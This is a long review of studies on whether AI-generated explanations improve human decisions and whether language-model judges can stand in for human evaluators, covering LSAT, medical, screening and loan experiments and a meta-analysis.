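Accuracy is 0.6 times the first column plus 0.4 times the second, so 16 points of the 24-point gain came from accepting more right answers and 8 from correcting more wrong ones. People who saw only the answers were too sceptical. Accepting every answer would have given them a score of 60%, and only the group that saw the model's explanations beat that. Even so, this group left more than half of the model's errors uncorrected.

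In the study's other task, people solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel in a grid of patterns. In an experiment with 100 people, accuracy was 25% without AI and between 53% and 61% with each of four kinds of AI support. Adding a written explanation, a heat map or probabilities to the model's answer made no significant difference. People with written explanations accepted 84% of the model's right answers but recovered from only 16% of its errors. That was the lowest recovery rate of the four, though the differences in recovery were just short of significant.

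A smaller experiment with 27 people separated the effect of the answer from that of the explanation. Participants first solved each puzzle alone, then saw the model's answer, and then saw a written explanation or a heat map. They could change their own answer at each step. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the model's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their average confidence hardly changed after they saw the model's answer (3.66 to 3.61 out of 5), but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

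### Can readers check the reasoning?

The most natural account of these differences is that an explanation improves decisions when readers can check it. An LSAT question includes everything needed to answer it, so readers can compare each step of an argument with the text. The facts about a student, however, do not settle whether she passed. Readers can confirm an explanation's claim that she studies for five to ten hours a week and rarely misses school, but this does not tell them whether the prediction is right, because the same can be true of a student who fails.

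The results of *Who's the Author?* fit this account. Bao, Baumler and colleagues asked 95 people to identify who had written a text, a task in which laypeople may struggle to find the relevant features of style. Neither of the two kinds of explanation tested improved overall accuracy.

Other results fit less well. Explanations did not help with visual puzzles, even though readers can inspect every panel. Matching a verbal description to a pattern may be hard, but the models also differed, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet explaining the puzzles and ChatGPT-5 the LSAT questions. The expert explanations for the LSAT questions were presumably as easy to check as the model's, but accuracy with them was only 55.5%. In the study by Palod and colleagues, exam participants who could not solve a problem still judged the answer more accurately when they saw a trace. Following a line of algebra is easier than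 finding it, so being able to check an explanation is a matter of degree.

The LSAT result needs to be replicated because it comes from 20 people per group, and the paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy and error recovery, so at least one is probably a mistake. Marusich and colleagues describe an earlier LSAT study, by Bo and colleagues, in which help from a language model raised people's accuracy by 10%, but people with the model still did 4% worse than the model alone.

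A direct test would keep the questions, answers and explanations the same and vary only whether readers can see the passage. If the benefit disappeared without the passage, checking would be the cause. Until someone runs that test, the account is plausible but unproven. One reason for caution is that a large share of the LSAT gain came from readers accepting right answers, which well-written arguments can also bring about by persuasion. The improvement in error recovery is better evidence that readers checked.

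### Sources and contradictions

Links to sources may help when an explanation gives readers too little to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. Participants ended up agreeing with 33 of ChatGPT's 34 correct first responses and nine of its 13 incorrect ones.

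Participants who checked sources often avoided these mistakes. One question was how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on every square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. The participant at first accepted its answer, then checked the sources and corrected the error. But in 4 of the 30 cases in which participants checked sources, they still gave ChatGPT's wrong answer.

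Contradictions also made people more careful. One ChatGPT response stated both that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo and that each had hosted them twice. Participants who noticed such contradictions tended to ask further questions.

In the main experiment, Kim and colleagues showed 308 people answers to eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The eight answers covered every combination of right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, and so did inconsistencies within an explanation.

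The choice of questions may have exaggerated overreliance. The researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Since the questions were yes or no, the model's wrong answer was usually the one most people already believed. Some participants who accepted it may have been relying on their own mistaken belief, and the explanation may have worked by confirming that belief.

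The results support adding sources to explanations of factual answers, but not adding contradictions. A contradiction is a useful warning, but a more fluent model may make the same factual mistake without contradicting itself.

### The average over many experiments

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled the results of 33 studies from 27 articles, all of which measured whether people made the right choice in a classification task. About 7,700 participants were included in the comparison between AI advice alone and AI advice with an explanation.

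The average benefit of the explanation was 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.16. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with explanations would outscore a randomly chosen person without them about 53 times in 100. The corresponding figure in the LSAT experiment was at least 85 in 100, an extreme result for this literature.

The true average may be smaller. Haag graded the studies for risk of bias, for example from poorly documented randomization. The benefit of explanations was 0.28 in the studies with a high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was not significantly different from zero. Advice with explanations improved performance by 0.52 compared with no AI support, so most of that improvement comes from the advice itself, as it did with the visual puzzles.

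The analysis is only indirect evidence about natural-language explanations, because it mostly covers three other types: scores for parts of the input, similar examples and counterfactuals. The benefit did not differ significantly among these three. Free text written by a language model could help more because people find it easier to follow, or less because it is more persuasive. The newer experiments with text suggest that both happen, depending on the task.

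### Actionability, personalization, controllability and novelty

Researchers have measured the remaining user-centred properties far less thoroughly than trust or reliance. To measure actionability, Kim and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 7 whether a response included information that helped them determine their final answer. They reasoned that even a wrong response can be a useful starting point. Sharma and colleagues had people rate a similar statement about choosing a headline, and the ratings did not differ whether the explanation was genuine, false or missing. Both items measure whether people felt helped, but not whether they took a better next step.

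The evidence on personalization is weaker still. In some versions that Sharma and colleagues tested, the model could draw on earlier texts by the journalist who wrote the article. Participants ranked these responses higher, but they were pretending to be reporters, and the earlier texts were not theirs. The result shows that people like responses with more supporting material, but it doesn't show that they benefit from personalization.

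The think-aloud study gives a first indication of how controllability affects people's decisions. Participants answered three questions in their own way, then went through them again with a list of suggested follow-up prompts, such as a request to explain why the answer might be wrong. They changed their final answer in 3 of 47 cases, each time from wrong to right. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. Being able to question the model made people more confident far more often than it corrected them, though 16 participants are too few to estimate either effect. In one case, ChatGPT had given two different years for Tesla's first car, and the participant reached the right answer after three more rounds of questions about the individual facts.

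None of these experiments measured novelty directly. The exam study came closest by breaking down its results by familiarity, since an explanation can tell people little about a problem they have already solved. Explanations gave some benefit to participants, except those who thought they knew the answer. A proper study would test what people know before and after reading the explanation, then check whether those who learned something also made better decisions.

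## Can a language model stand in for the human evaluator?

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so several of the experiments on decisions had only 20 or 25 participants per group. Model judges are cheaper. Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) collected almost nine million ratings from 14 models and about 10,000 from 216 people for *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*.

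Language models can replace human evaluators in two ways, by rating explanations or by taking a participant's place in an experiment. Each use needs its own evidence that the model responds as people do, because a model that can recognize a clear explanation may not make the mistakes that people make after reading it.

### Rating explanations

Wardatzky and colleagues studied explanations of film recommendations. Their recommender follows links in a database, for example from a film the user has watched to its genre, and from there to another film. A language model wrote the explanations using 18 prompts. Language models then rated every explanation from 1 to 5 on six statements, such as "I am satisfied with the explanation", and people rated a sample from five of the prompts.

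| What the prompt added | People's average | Model judges' average |
|---|---|---|
| Lay reader, aim of transparency | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Lay reader, aim of transparency, viewing history | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| Lay reader, viewing history | 3.50 | 3.47 |
| Viewing history | 3.49 | 3.58 |
| The links that the recommender followed | 3.12 | 2.61 |

The top four averages are so close that their order means little. The one clear result is that people and judges both rated the last prompt lowest, and it was the only one of the five that included how the recommender had found the film. The prompt that people rated highest had no information about the user, so the model invented the user's tastes. Neither people nor judges reliably noticed such inventions, though people might notice them more often in recommendations made for themselves.

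Grok 4.1 Fast was the judge that agreed most closely with people on individual explanations, scoring 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It ordered roughly seven in ten pairs of explanations the same way people did. But people hardly agreed with one another (0.11 at most), so there was no common human opinion for a judge to match. The judges' ratings also varied less than people's, so a study that used only judges would understate how much readers differ.

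Model judges can fail to match human ratings even when people mostly agree with one another. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* had 48 people rate self-explanations from models, both in full form and compressed to store each parameter less precisely. The raters agreed fairly well, at 0.71 for ordinary explanations and 0.64 for counterfactual ones. The model judges also mostly agreed with one another, but their ratings correlated weakly, sometimes negatively, and never significantly with people's. Agreement among several model judges is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right. The compression changed the explanations only slightly, and the paper suggests that judges may rely on fluency and length when differences in quality are subtle.

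Agreement also depends on the question. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), 12 people and several model judges assessed 24 explanations of software failures. They largely agreed on whether an explanation gave the cause and a useful next step. They agreed less on whether it was brief, and people also disagreed with each other about that. Questions that need expertise are harder. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared model judges with a legal expert on whether selected passages justified the outcomes of human rights cases. Agreement was fair at best, and the 30 documents were too few to measure it reliably.

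### Planted errors and missing steps

Researchers can also test a judge on texts with known faults, which requires no human ratings. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) replaced one step in each of 450 correct solutions to mathematics problems with a plausible but illogical one. The judge o4-mini caught 92% of these steps and wrongly flagged 10% of correct ones, while DeepSeek-V3.1 caught 95% but wrongly flagged 30%.

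These false alarms matter because most steps in a real solution are sound. If 5 in every 100 steps were faulty, only about 32% of o4-mini's flags and 14% of DeepSeek's would be correct. When the judges had to find the faulty step in a whole solution, they identified it exactly in 56% to 68% of cases, and they reported an error in 40% to 55% of solutions that had none.

The judges were worse at noticing missing steps. After Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the steps in the middle of each solution, the judges still gave completeness scores of about 3 out of 4. Mittal and Arike conclude that judges treat text that reads smoothly as complete. The three judges are models from 2025, so current models may do better.

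Mittal and Arike's benchmark tests whether the reasoning is logically sound, though they describe it as a test of faithfulness. Like a human reader, a language model judge can't tell from the text alone whether the stated reasoning gives the evaluated model's real reasons.

### Length and other biases

In the film study, longer explanations got higher ratings from both people (a correlation of 0.46) and language-model judges (0.51). Explanations that were harder to read also got higher ratings, especially from the judges. Because people also favor longer explanations, a judge's preference for length can help it predict their ratings. That preference is still a problem, because in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made readers more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

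One remedy is to compare explanations of equal length. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) assembled explanations from the reasoning shared by many attempts at a problem, and compared them with randomly assembled explanations of the same answer and length. Claude Opus 5.5 chose the ones built from shared reasoning 61% of the time.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) reviews other biases in judges, such as favouring a response because of its position in a list or because it matches majority opinion. An evaluator can offset position bias by showing each pair in both orders. Judges that interpret a criterion differently from the prompt are harder to correct. In the film study, people's ratings of whether an explanation would help them spot wrong recommendations rose and fell with their other ratings, but the judges' did not. Wardatzky and colleagues therefore recommend testing each rating question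 before giving it to a judge.

### Predictions by judges and by people

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth gave people and model judges the same before-and-after simulatability test, using yes-or-no questions with follow-ups. In one item, GPT-4 had answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley. The follow-up asked whether the Oscars could replace them if they had the size, shape and weight of bowling pins.

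Two judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger GPT-4.1, predicted the answers of three models. Explanations raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by an average of 0.31 and GPT-4.1's by 0.15. GPT-4.1 gained less because it already predicted more answers correctly without explanations. Post-hoc explanations helped the judges about as much as reasoning traces did.

The human participants were 28 student volunteers, most of them frequent users of language models. They saw only GPT-4's explanations, for 50 questions with seven follow-ups each, so their results are not directly comparable with the judges' averages. With the explanations, their accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.634, a difference of seven of the 350 follow-ups, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some of that increase may come from seeing each question a second time, but the explanations clearly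 raised confidence more than accuracy. One participant gave up a correct prediction because the explanation had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs.

The scoring rules account for much of the difference between judges and people. Judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, whereas people had to choose yes or no. On one set of questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo guessed 44% of the time without the explanation and 77% of the time with it. When it guessed, its accuracy rose only from 81% to 85%. Its overall accuracy therefore rose by 30 percentage points, but would have risen by only 2 if it had guessed as often as it did without the explanation.

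Averaged over all the tests with GPT-4's explanations, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy when guessing rose by about 2 points and GPT-4.1's by about 3, close to the 2-point rise for people. This comparison is rough because explanations also led the model judges to attempt questions they would otherwise have skipped. Still, it suggests that explanations mainly made the judges more willing to guess, much as they made people more confident.

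The choice of follow-up questions also changed the results. Language models wrote some of them, and Hong and Roth created the rest by changing the original question in set ways, such as replacing a key term, turning "all" into "some", or adding a relevant fact. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually gained most when a key term changed, while GPT-4.1 gained more reliably from changes such as "all" to "some".

When the follow-up added a fact, GPT-4.1 predicted 63% of the answers correctly without an explanation, compared with 41% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it had less room to improve. Explanations helped people most on these questions, raising their accuracy from 76% to 82%, though that is only three more correct answers in 50. On follow-ups written by language models, explanations substantially improved both judges' predictions but did not improve people's on average. An evaluator who uses a judge to pick the most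 informative questions may therefore pick ones where explanations don't help people.

GPT-3.5 Turbo made the same prediction as people 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them. Random guesses would match 50% of the time. GPT-4.1, the stronger judge, was no better a substitute for people, matching them in only about 57% of cases according to the breakdown in the paper's appendix.

### When a ranking survives a biased judge

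An evaluator who only wants to know which explanation works best may not need a judge that matches people's scores. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, had 14 models take part in adapted versions of five published human studies. They compared how the types of explanation ranked for models and for people, using a correlation that is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse.

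| Task | What the researchers ranked | Average correlation | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn a rule from explained examples | 3 types of explanation | 0.71 | −0.50 to 1.00 |
| Judge whether a person has a high income | 3 types | 0.67 | 0.50 to 1.00 |
| Rate interest in a recommended film | 6 types | 0.76 | 0.41 to 0.90 |
| Improve a diabetes model by editing its training data | 3 types | 0.57 | −0.50 to 1.00 |
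| Rate willingness to make changes to get a loan | 200 plans, by cost | 0.51 | 0.15 to 0.76 |

(The types include a control without explanations in the first three studies.)

The overall average was 0.65, but with only three types to rank, a random order scores 0.5 or better half the time. The number of exact matches is better evidence. In the three studies with three types, the models matched the human order exactly in 18 of 42 attempts, and chance would produce about seven. The 42 attempts are not independent, since similar models may make similar mistakes. The loan study is a weaker test because it checks only whether models, like people, are less willing to follow more costly plans.

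Kenny and colleagues also explain when a biased judge still gives the right order. Suppose people score 60% on a task with explanation A and 54% with explanation B, while the judge scores 80% with A and 77% with B. The judge's scores are 20 points too high for A and 23 points too high for B. These errors differ by 3 points, less than the 6-point gap between people's scores, so A still comes first. If the judge scored 83% with B, its errors would differ by 9 points and B would wrongly come first. In general, the order is safe if

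|*e*<sub>A</sub> − *e*<sub>B</sub>| < |*h*<sub>A</sub> − *h*<sub>B</sub>|

where *h* is people's average score with an explanation and *e* is the judge's error, meaning its score minus theirs. The order can also survive when this condition fails, if the errors happen to exaggerate A's lead.

Checking this condition in a new study requires human data, because both sides of it depend on people's scores. The gaps between people's scores for different explanation types are also often small. In the original version of the rule-learning study, people's accuracy was 63.6% with counterfactual explanations, 61.4% with causal ones and 59.0% with neither. A judge would be sure to reproduce this order only if its errors for neighbouring types differed by less than about 2 points. Kenny and colleagues found that models reproduced the human order more often when the human gap was larger.

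The rankings were least reliable when the task was to improve a diabetes model. Two Claude models scored −0.50, with wide margins of error, and only five of the 14 models had margins entirely above zero. The differences in the human results were small in this study, and the language models sometimes misread the data or misused feedback on their earlier attempts.

Another failure came from the task of identifying people's professions from short biographies. The models did so well without advice that explanations could do little to improve their performance. Kenny and colleagues left this task out of their main results, so the average of 0.65 doesn't include it.

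A suggested starting point is about 100 responses per model, since samples of that size preserved 93% of the pairwise orderings in the full data. That figure measures whether a judge's ranking is stable, not whether it matches people's rankings, and collecting more responses does not remove a judge's bias. Many of the explanations in these studies were scores, rules or similar cases, so the results are only indirect evidence about free text written by a language model.

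### Estimating how many people will rely on an answer

A hospital that wants to know how often its doctors will accept wrong advice needs more than a ranking. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) compared models with the people in an earlier experiment, Rel-A.I. Those people saw the beginning of an AI system's answer, with wording that showed how certain the system was, and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves.

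People relied on confidently worded answers about college mathematics 90% of the time. The model Phi-3.5 mini did so 95% of the time, but Qwen2.5 7B did so only 5% of the time. When the wording was unsure, people relied on 15% of the answers and Phi relied on 83%, so Phi's close match with people on confident answers was mostly coincidence.

Wang and Hu also tested larger models with a more careful method, and the best was still off by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Its estimates of the differences between subjects, such as mathematics and law, were off by 8.3 points, while assuming no difference would have been off by 4.6. Wang and Hu estimate that a second human experiment of the same size would differ from the first by about 3.5 points.

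The largest model, Qwen2.5 72B, ranked the 15 combinations of subject and wording much as people did, with a correlation of 0.87. But most of this ranking is easy to get right, because people rely more on confident wording. A rule that ignored the subject and used people's average for each level of certainty would have had a correlation of 0.94. The models tested are all older open models, and newer ones might come closer to people's rates.

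*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) found that models and people responded differently when small changes in wording greatly changed a question's meaning. Counterfactual inputs often contain such changes. The paper recommends checking models against human responses in every new application.

### What to hand over to a model judge

Model judges can answer narrow questions about what a text contains in place of human evaluators, such as whether it mentions a planted hint, gives a cause or suggests a next step. People should still check a sample of the verdicts. If the judge flags errors, people should also review every flag, because most may be false alarms. A reference text makes broader checks possible, as with the medical judge that compared a model's reasoning with experts' rationales.

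Language-model judges can also narrow down a long list of candidate explanations before a human test, as Wardatzky and colleagues suggest. Evaluators should use them to discard clearly weaker candidates, not to choose between close ones. They should test faithfulness first, because ratings alone would have eliminated the only explanations of film recommendations that drew on the recommender's actual links.

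A language model is also suitable as the predictor when the aim is to measure how much information an explanation carries about a model's behaviour, as in the study by Mayne and colleagues. The predictor isn't standing in for a person in that case, and the result doesn't show that people could use the information.

The evidence does not support using model judges to estimate people's trust, confidence or reliance, or to decide whether an explanation improves their decisions. A hospital could use a model judge to narrow 18 ways of explaining a suspected heart condition down to five, but it would still need to test those five on doctors to find out whether any of them leads doctors to accept wrong diagnoses.

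## Do results from the laboratory hold at work?

In most experiments on explanations, volunteers answer exam questions or puzzles for a small payment, and the explanation is already on the screen. At work, people's mistakes have consequences, they may have dozens of cases to get through, and they may be paid for something other than accuracy. The AI system may be wrong much less often than in the experiment, and users may never open its explanations. Any of these differences could change the result of an evaluation.

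Almost no studies test the same explanation both in a laboratory and at work, and none of the experiments described here did so. When a workplace result differs from a laboratory result, the difference may come from the model, the people or the task rather than the setting.

### When the task is a stand-in

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) examined two common shortcuts. One is a proxy task, in which participants predict the AI's answer instead of making their own decision. The other is to ask people how much they trust the system and which explanations they prefer. In the real task, people decided whether food contained more than 30% fat, with the AI's yes-or-no answer to help them (summarized in a lecture by the computer scientist Ranjay Krishna).

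Results on the proxy task did not predict results on the real decision task, and people's ratings during the real task did not predict how well they did on it.

Following the AI's explanation uncritically is the best strategy in the proxy task, where participants predict the AI's answer, but a poor one in the real task, where success also depends on noticing when the AI is wrong. Suppose the AI answers that an avocado salad is low in fat because it is mostly vegetables. A participant who follows that explanation predicts the AI's answer correctly in the proxy task but accepts a wrong answer in the real one.

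Buçinca and colleagues' results limit what simulatability tests can show about decisions. The tests are still useful to an auditor who wants to know how a system will treat the next applicant, because the auditor's real task is to predict what the system will do. The study's "actual" task was also an online experiment, so the results show that changing the question can change the conclusion even when neither task is done at work.

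### Right and wrong advice for medical students

An experiment by Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, comes closer to a real job. The researchers recruited 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth year through a large Chinese teaching hospital. Each student worked through 15 cases from a bank of exam questions, which asked for the right drug out of five. For each case, students divided 100 percentage points among the drugs, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. Half of the students also saw a written explanation of the advice.

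Khanna and colleagues define accuracy as the share of points placed on the right drug. The table gives average accuracy after the students had seen the advice.

| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 87.4% | 14.3% |
| Advice and explanation | 93.7% | 9.4% |
| Effect of the explanation | +6.3 points | −4.9 points |

The explanations made students more likely to follow the advice, whether it was right or wrong. Khanna and colleagues attribute this to fluency, since GPT-4o can generate equally convincing arguments for a wrong drug and a right one.

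GPT-4o's advice was right 73.4% of the time, so the explanations raised accuracy by 3.3 points on average. But a student who put all 100 points on the model's first choice every time would have averaged the same 73.4%, and the best of the four groups averaged only 72.1%. The explanations therefore brought students closer to copying the model but did not help any group outperform it.

The researchers took more care than most to imitate the incentives of a real decision. For each division of points, a student earned

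2 − Σ(*p* − *x*)² yuan

where *p* is the share of points on a drug, and *x* is 1 for the right drug and 0 for the others. Putting everything on the right drug paid 2 yuan, dividing the points equally paid 1.20, and putting everything on a wrong drug paid nothing. Students therefore lost money by being sure and wrong. Accurate answers also increased a donation to patients with ALS, a fatal nerve disease. The donations came to $268 in total, or about a dollar per student, so the patients' stake in each answer was tiny compared with that of a patient in a hospital.

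### How often the advice has to be right

Whether these explanations help on average depends on how often the advice is right. If that share is *q*, the gain when the advice is right is *g*, and the loss when it is wrong is *l*, then

average effect = *qg* − (1 − *q*)*l*

The effect is zero when *q* = *l* / (*g* + *l*). For the medical students, this is 4.9 / (6.3 + 4.9), or 0.44. Explanations raise their average accuracy if the advice is right more than about 44% of the time.

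The better figure for the break-even is 44%. The abstract of an earlier draft, *AI Transparency Paradox*, gives a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6, which would put the break-even at 52%, but the draft's main table already contains a gain of 6.3 and a loss of 4.9.

The experiment also varied the format of the advice. Some students saw a single recommendation, and others saw the model's top two drugs with a probability for each. The next table applies the formula to each format's results at different shares of correct advice.

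| Share of advice that is right | All students | Single recommendation | Two drugs with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +5.2 | +5.6 | +4.7 |
| 73.4% (as in the experiment) | +3.3 | +4.0 | +2.6 |
| 50% | +0.7 | +1.8 | −0.3 |
| 30% | −1.5 | −0.2 | −2.8 |
| Break-even | 44% | 32% | 52% |

Many laboratory studies make half of the answers wrong, as Palod and colleagues did with their exam problems. If Khanna and colleagues had done the same, the average benefit would have shrunk from 3.3 points to 0.7, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. For students who saw probabilities, the benefit would have become a slight harm, even with the same explanations and the same reactions to them.

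A test set in which half of the AI's answers are wrong is a sensible choice for measuring overreliance, because participants need to see enough wrong answers. But the average result from such a set doesn't reliably predict results at work, where the AI's error rate may be different. Evaluators should report the effects of explanations separately for right and wrong advice, so that a hospital can estimate the average effect using its own system's error rate.

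The break-even could be as low as 19% or as high as 62%, at the extremes of the draft's 95% margins of error for the gain and the loss. The losses of 3.1 and 6.6 points in the two formats do not differ by more than chance could produce, although Khanna and colleagues write that probabilities amplify the harm of explanations. After wrong advice with an explanation, students who saw probabilities still put more points on the right drug (11.6%) than students who saw a single recommendation (7.3%).

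Another experiment with medical students suggests a much higher break-even point. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (2026), Teng, Tan and colleagues randomized 111 students and found that misleading explanations significantly reduced diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. If correct explanations truly gave no gain, explanations would reduce accuracy on average unless the advice was always right. A gain too small to detect with 111 students would lower the break-even point, but the two studies show that one experiment's figure can't be applied to medicine in general.

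The effect of explanations also depends on how hard the cases are. The draft by Khanna and colleagues gives separate results for students who favoured the right drug before seeing the advice and students who did not. In the first group, explanations added 0.6 points when the advice was right and subtracted 14.4 when it was wrong, so the advice would have to be right 96% of the time for explanations to break even. In the second group, they added 13.8 and subtracted 1.3, which puts the break-even at 9%. Experiments that use hard questions therefore make explanations look more useful than they would be in routine work, where staff are usually right without help.

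Khanna and colleagues propose explaining advice only when the model's confidence is above the 85th percentile, and calculate that this would be worth more than explaining everything. The average effects don't support the proposal. Explaining that 15% of the advice could add at most 0.9 points overall, even if all of it were right. About 69% of the remaining advice would then be right, well above the break-even point, so withholding those explanations would prevent more good than harm. The policy can work only if explanations do far more harm when the model is unsure.

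### The MIT Solve experiment

MIT Solve runs yearly competitions for social enterprises, with up to $1 million in funding. It receives more applications than its reviewers can study closely, so screeners first decide which ones meet a minimum standard. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at this stage with 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts connected with MIT Solve and 156 volunteers from its community. The evaluators made 3,002 decisions on 48 real submissions to a competition on health equity.

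Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions: no AI, a GPT-4 recommendation to pass or fail the submission, or the same kind of recommendation with a written rationale. Some criteria were objective, so an evaluator could check them against the application, and others were subjective and called for an opinion.

The researchers' reading of this experiment has changed considerably. In the first version of the working paper, from 2024, they were fairly hopeful. Evaluators with either kind of AI support were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a submission than those without it. On subjective criteria, they followed the AI's advice 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale, while on objective criteria the rationale made no significant difference. The researchers also tracked mouse movements. Evaluators who clicked more when the AI recommended failing a submission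 on objective grounds overrode it more often, especially if it gave a rationale, and the researchers took this as a sign of scrutiny. A summary by the Harvard Business School AI Institute presented AI as a sounding board for subjective judgements.

The 2025 conference version has a new title, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. It reports that both groups with AI made better decisions than evaluators working alone, but that the rationales increased compliance without improving quality. Lane and colleagues now suspected that evaluators were using the text's coherence as a shortcut.

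The newest version reaches a more negative conclusion. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that the researchers now conclude that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without rationales. The rationales reduced "productive overrides", in which an evaluator correctly rejects bad advice, by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". Evaluators became especially willing to follow advice to reject, and turned down more submissions that an expert panel wanted to advance.

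The early and late readings are less contradictory than they seem. The early one is based on how often evaluators followed or overrode the AI. An override can look like good oversight even when it is wrong, so the later versions checked decisions against the panel's. People who click more could also override more even if a rationale makes fewer people inclined to click.

Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's account of the newest version, reports that evaluators agreed with the AI 54% of the time when they did not see its advice and roughly 75% of the time in both groups that did. In the working-paper version, Lane and Boussioux give the increase as 19 percentage points, which fits these figures; the conference abstract's "19% more likely" would raise agreement only from 54% to 64%. Since agreement was about the same with and without a rationale, the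 rationales can't have made evaluators much more compliant overall and must mainly have affected which advice they followed.

The benchmark is also based on the opinions of four experts, who decided which submissions deserved to advance. Nobody knows which would have succeeded. Their judgment is a weaker standard than an exam's answer key, but it is the one screening processes normally use.

### What a mistake costs

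Exams usually count all wrong answers equally, but in screening decisions at work, passing a weak submission and rejecting a strong one can do very different amounts of harm. Explanations that reduce one kind of mistake and increase the other may therefore be good for one organization and bad for another. Suppose explanations stop evaluators from passing six weak submissions but lead them to reject four strong ones. The evaluators make two fewer mistakes, but the explanations are worth having only if rejecting a strong submission does less than one and a half times as much harm as passing a weak one.

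For early screening, that condition probably fails. A weak submission that passes takes some time at the next stage, whereas a strong one that fails is lost. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?*, on the organization's later use of an AI screening tool, calls wrongly passing a submission the safer error. By that standard, the rationales in the experiment shifted mistakes toward the worse error, wrongly rejecting a submission. According to Okoone, Lane and colleagues suggest that the same caution could be useful in fraud detection or quality control, because investigating a harmless transaction costs little compared with missing a fraudulent one.

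MIT Solve's experience also shows that a system can give good verdicts with poor reasons. Staff audited 80 submissions that the tool had passed or failed and agreed with it on 70. But in 53% of the submissions that both the tool and the staff had failed, the staff considered at least one of the tool's listed reasons wrong. They judged 63% of its written rationales clear and accurate enough to send to applicants, and MIT Solve decided it was not ready to send them. A wrong reason for a right verdict is more harmful to an applicant, who may rewrite a proposal because of it, than to an evaluator inside the organization.

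### Workload, incentives and the cases people see

The effect of workload is mostly inferred. Lane and Boussioux say the oversight paradox occurs under high cognitive load, and screening dozens of dense applications fits that description. But the experiment did not compare busy evaluators with less busy ones, so it can't show that a lighter load would have made evaluators more critical of the rationales. Such an effect is plausible given the time-pressure experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, in which simpler explanations sped people up but increased the risk of overreliance.

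People's incentive to check the advice depends on how often it is wrong. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that the more reliable an AI system becomes, the more it can cost an organization to motivate people to oversee it. Suppose checking one recommendation takes a dollar's worth of effort, and a reviewer earns a bonus for each error she finds. A $4 bonus makes checking worthwhile if 27 in 100 recommendations are wrong, as in the medical experiment, but the bonus has to exceed $100 if only one in 100 is wrong.

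*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, reports a similar result from a field experiment with recruiters, who made less effort when the AI seemed very good. The Harvard Business School AI Institute cites it as a case of over-reliance. This suggests that the loss from wrong advice grows as the system improves, whereas the break-even formula treats it as fixed. The medical students' loss of 4.9 points might therefore be too low an estimate for a system that is right 95% of the time. The average effect could still be positive because wrong answers would be so rare, but people would be less likely to catch them.

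The share of wrong advice that people see can also differ from the system's overall error rate. MIT Solve's tool, for example, passed or failed the clear cases itself and sent the doubtful ones to staff. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases. It decides the 80 cases in which it is most confident and gets 72 of them right. It is then right in only eight of the 20 cases left for people, or 40%. If staff saw its recommendations and explanations for those 20 cases, the accuracy of the advice they saw would be below the medical students' break-even, even though the model's overall accuracy of 80% is far above that level.

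Higher stakes may have the opposite effect. According to Okoone, Lane and colleagues propose further tests at later stages of selection because decision-makers there have fewer options, more information and stronger reasons to verify what the AI tells them. No experiment discussed here varied only the stakes.

### People who would rather not know

Laboratory participants usually have to look at the explanation. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, let people choose whether to see it. Participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans from a private American lender, using an AI's predictions of who would default. Some explanations revealed that the AI penalized borrowers who were female or not white. Participants who saw this were more likely to override the recommendation that would have made the most money.

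When their bonuses depended on repayment, participants sought out the predictions but avoided the explanations. Chan says this is consistent with willful ignorance, since avoiding the explanations let people profit from the discrimination without having to see it. The avoidance faded when Chan presented the explanations as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographic details, which suggests that participants were not just saving time.

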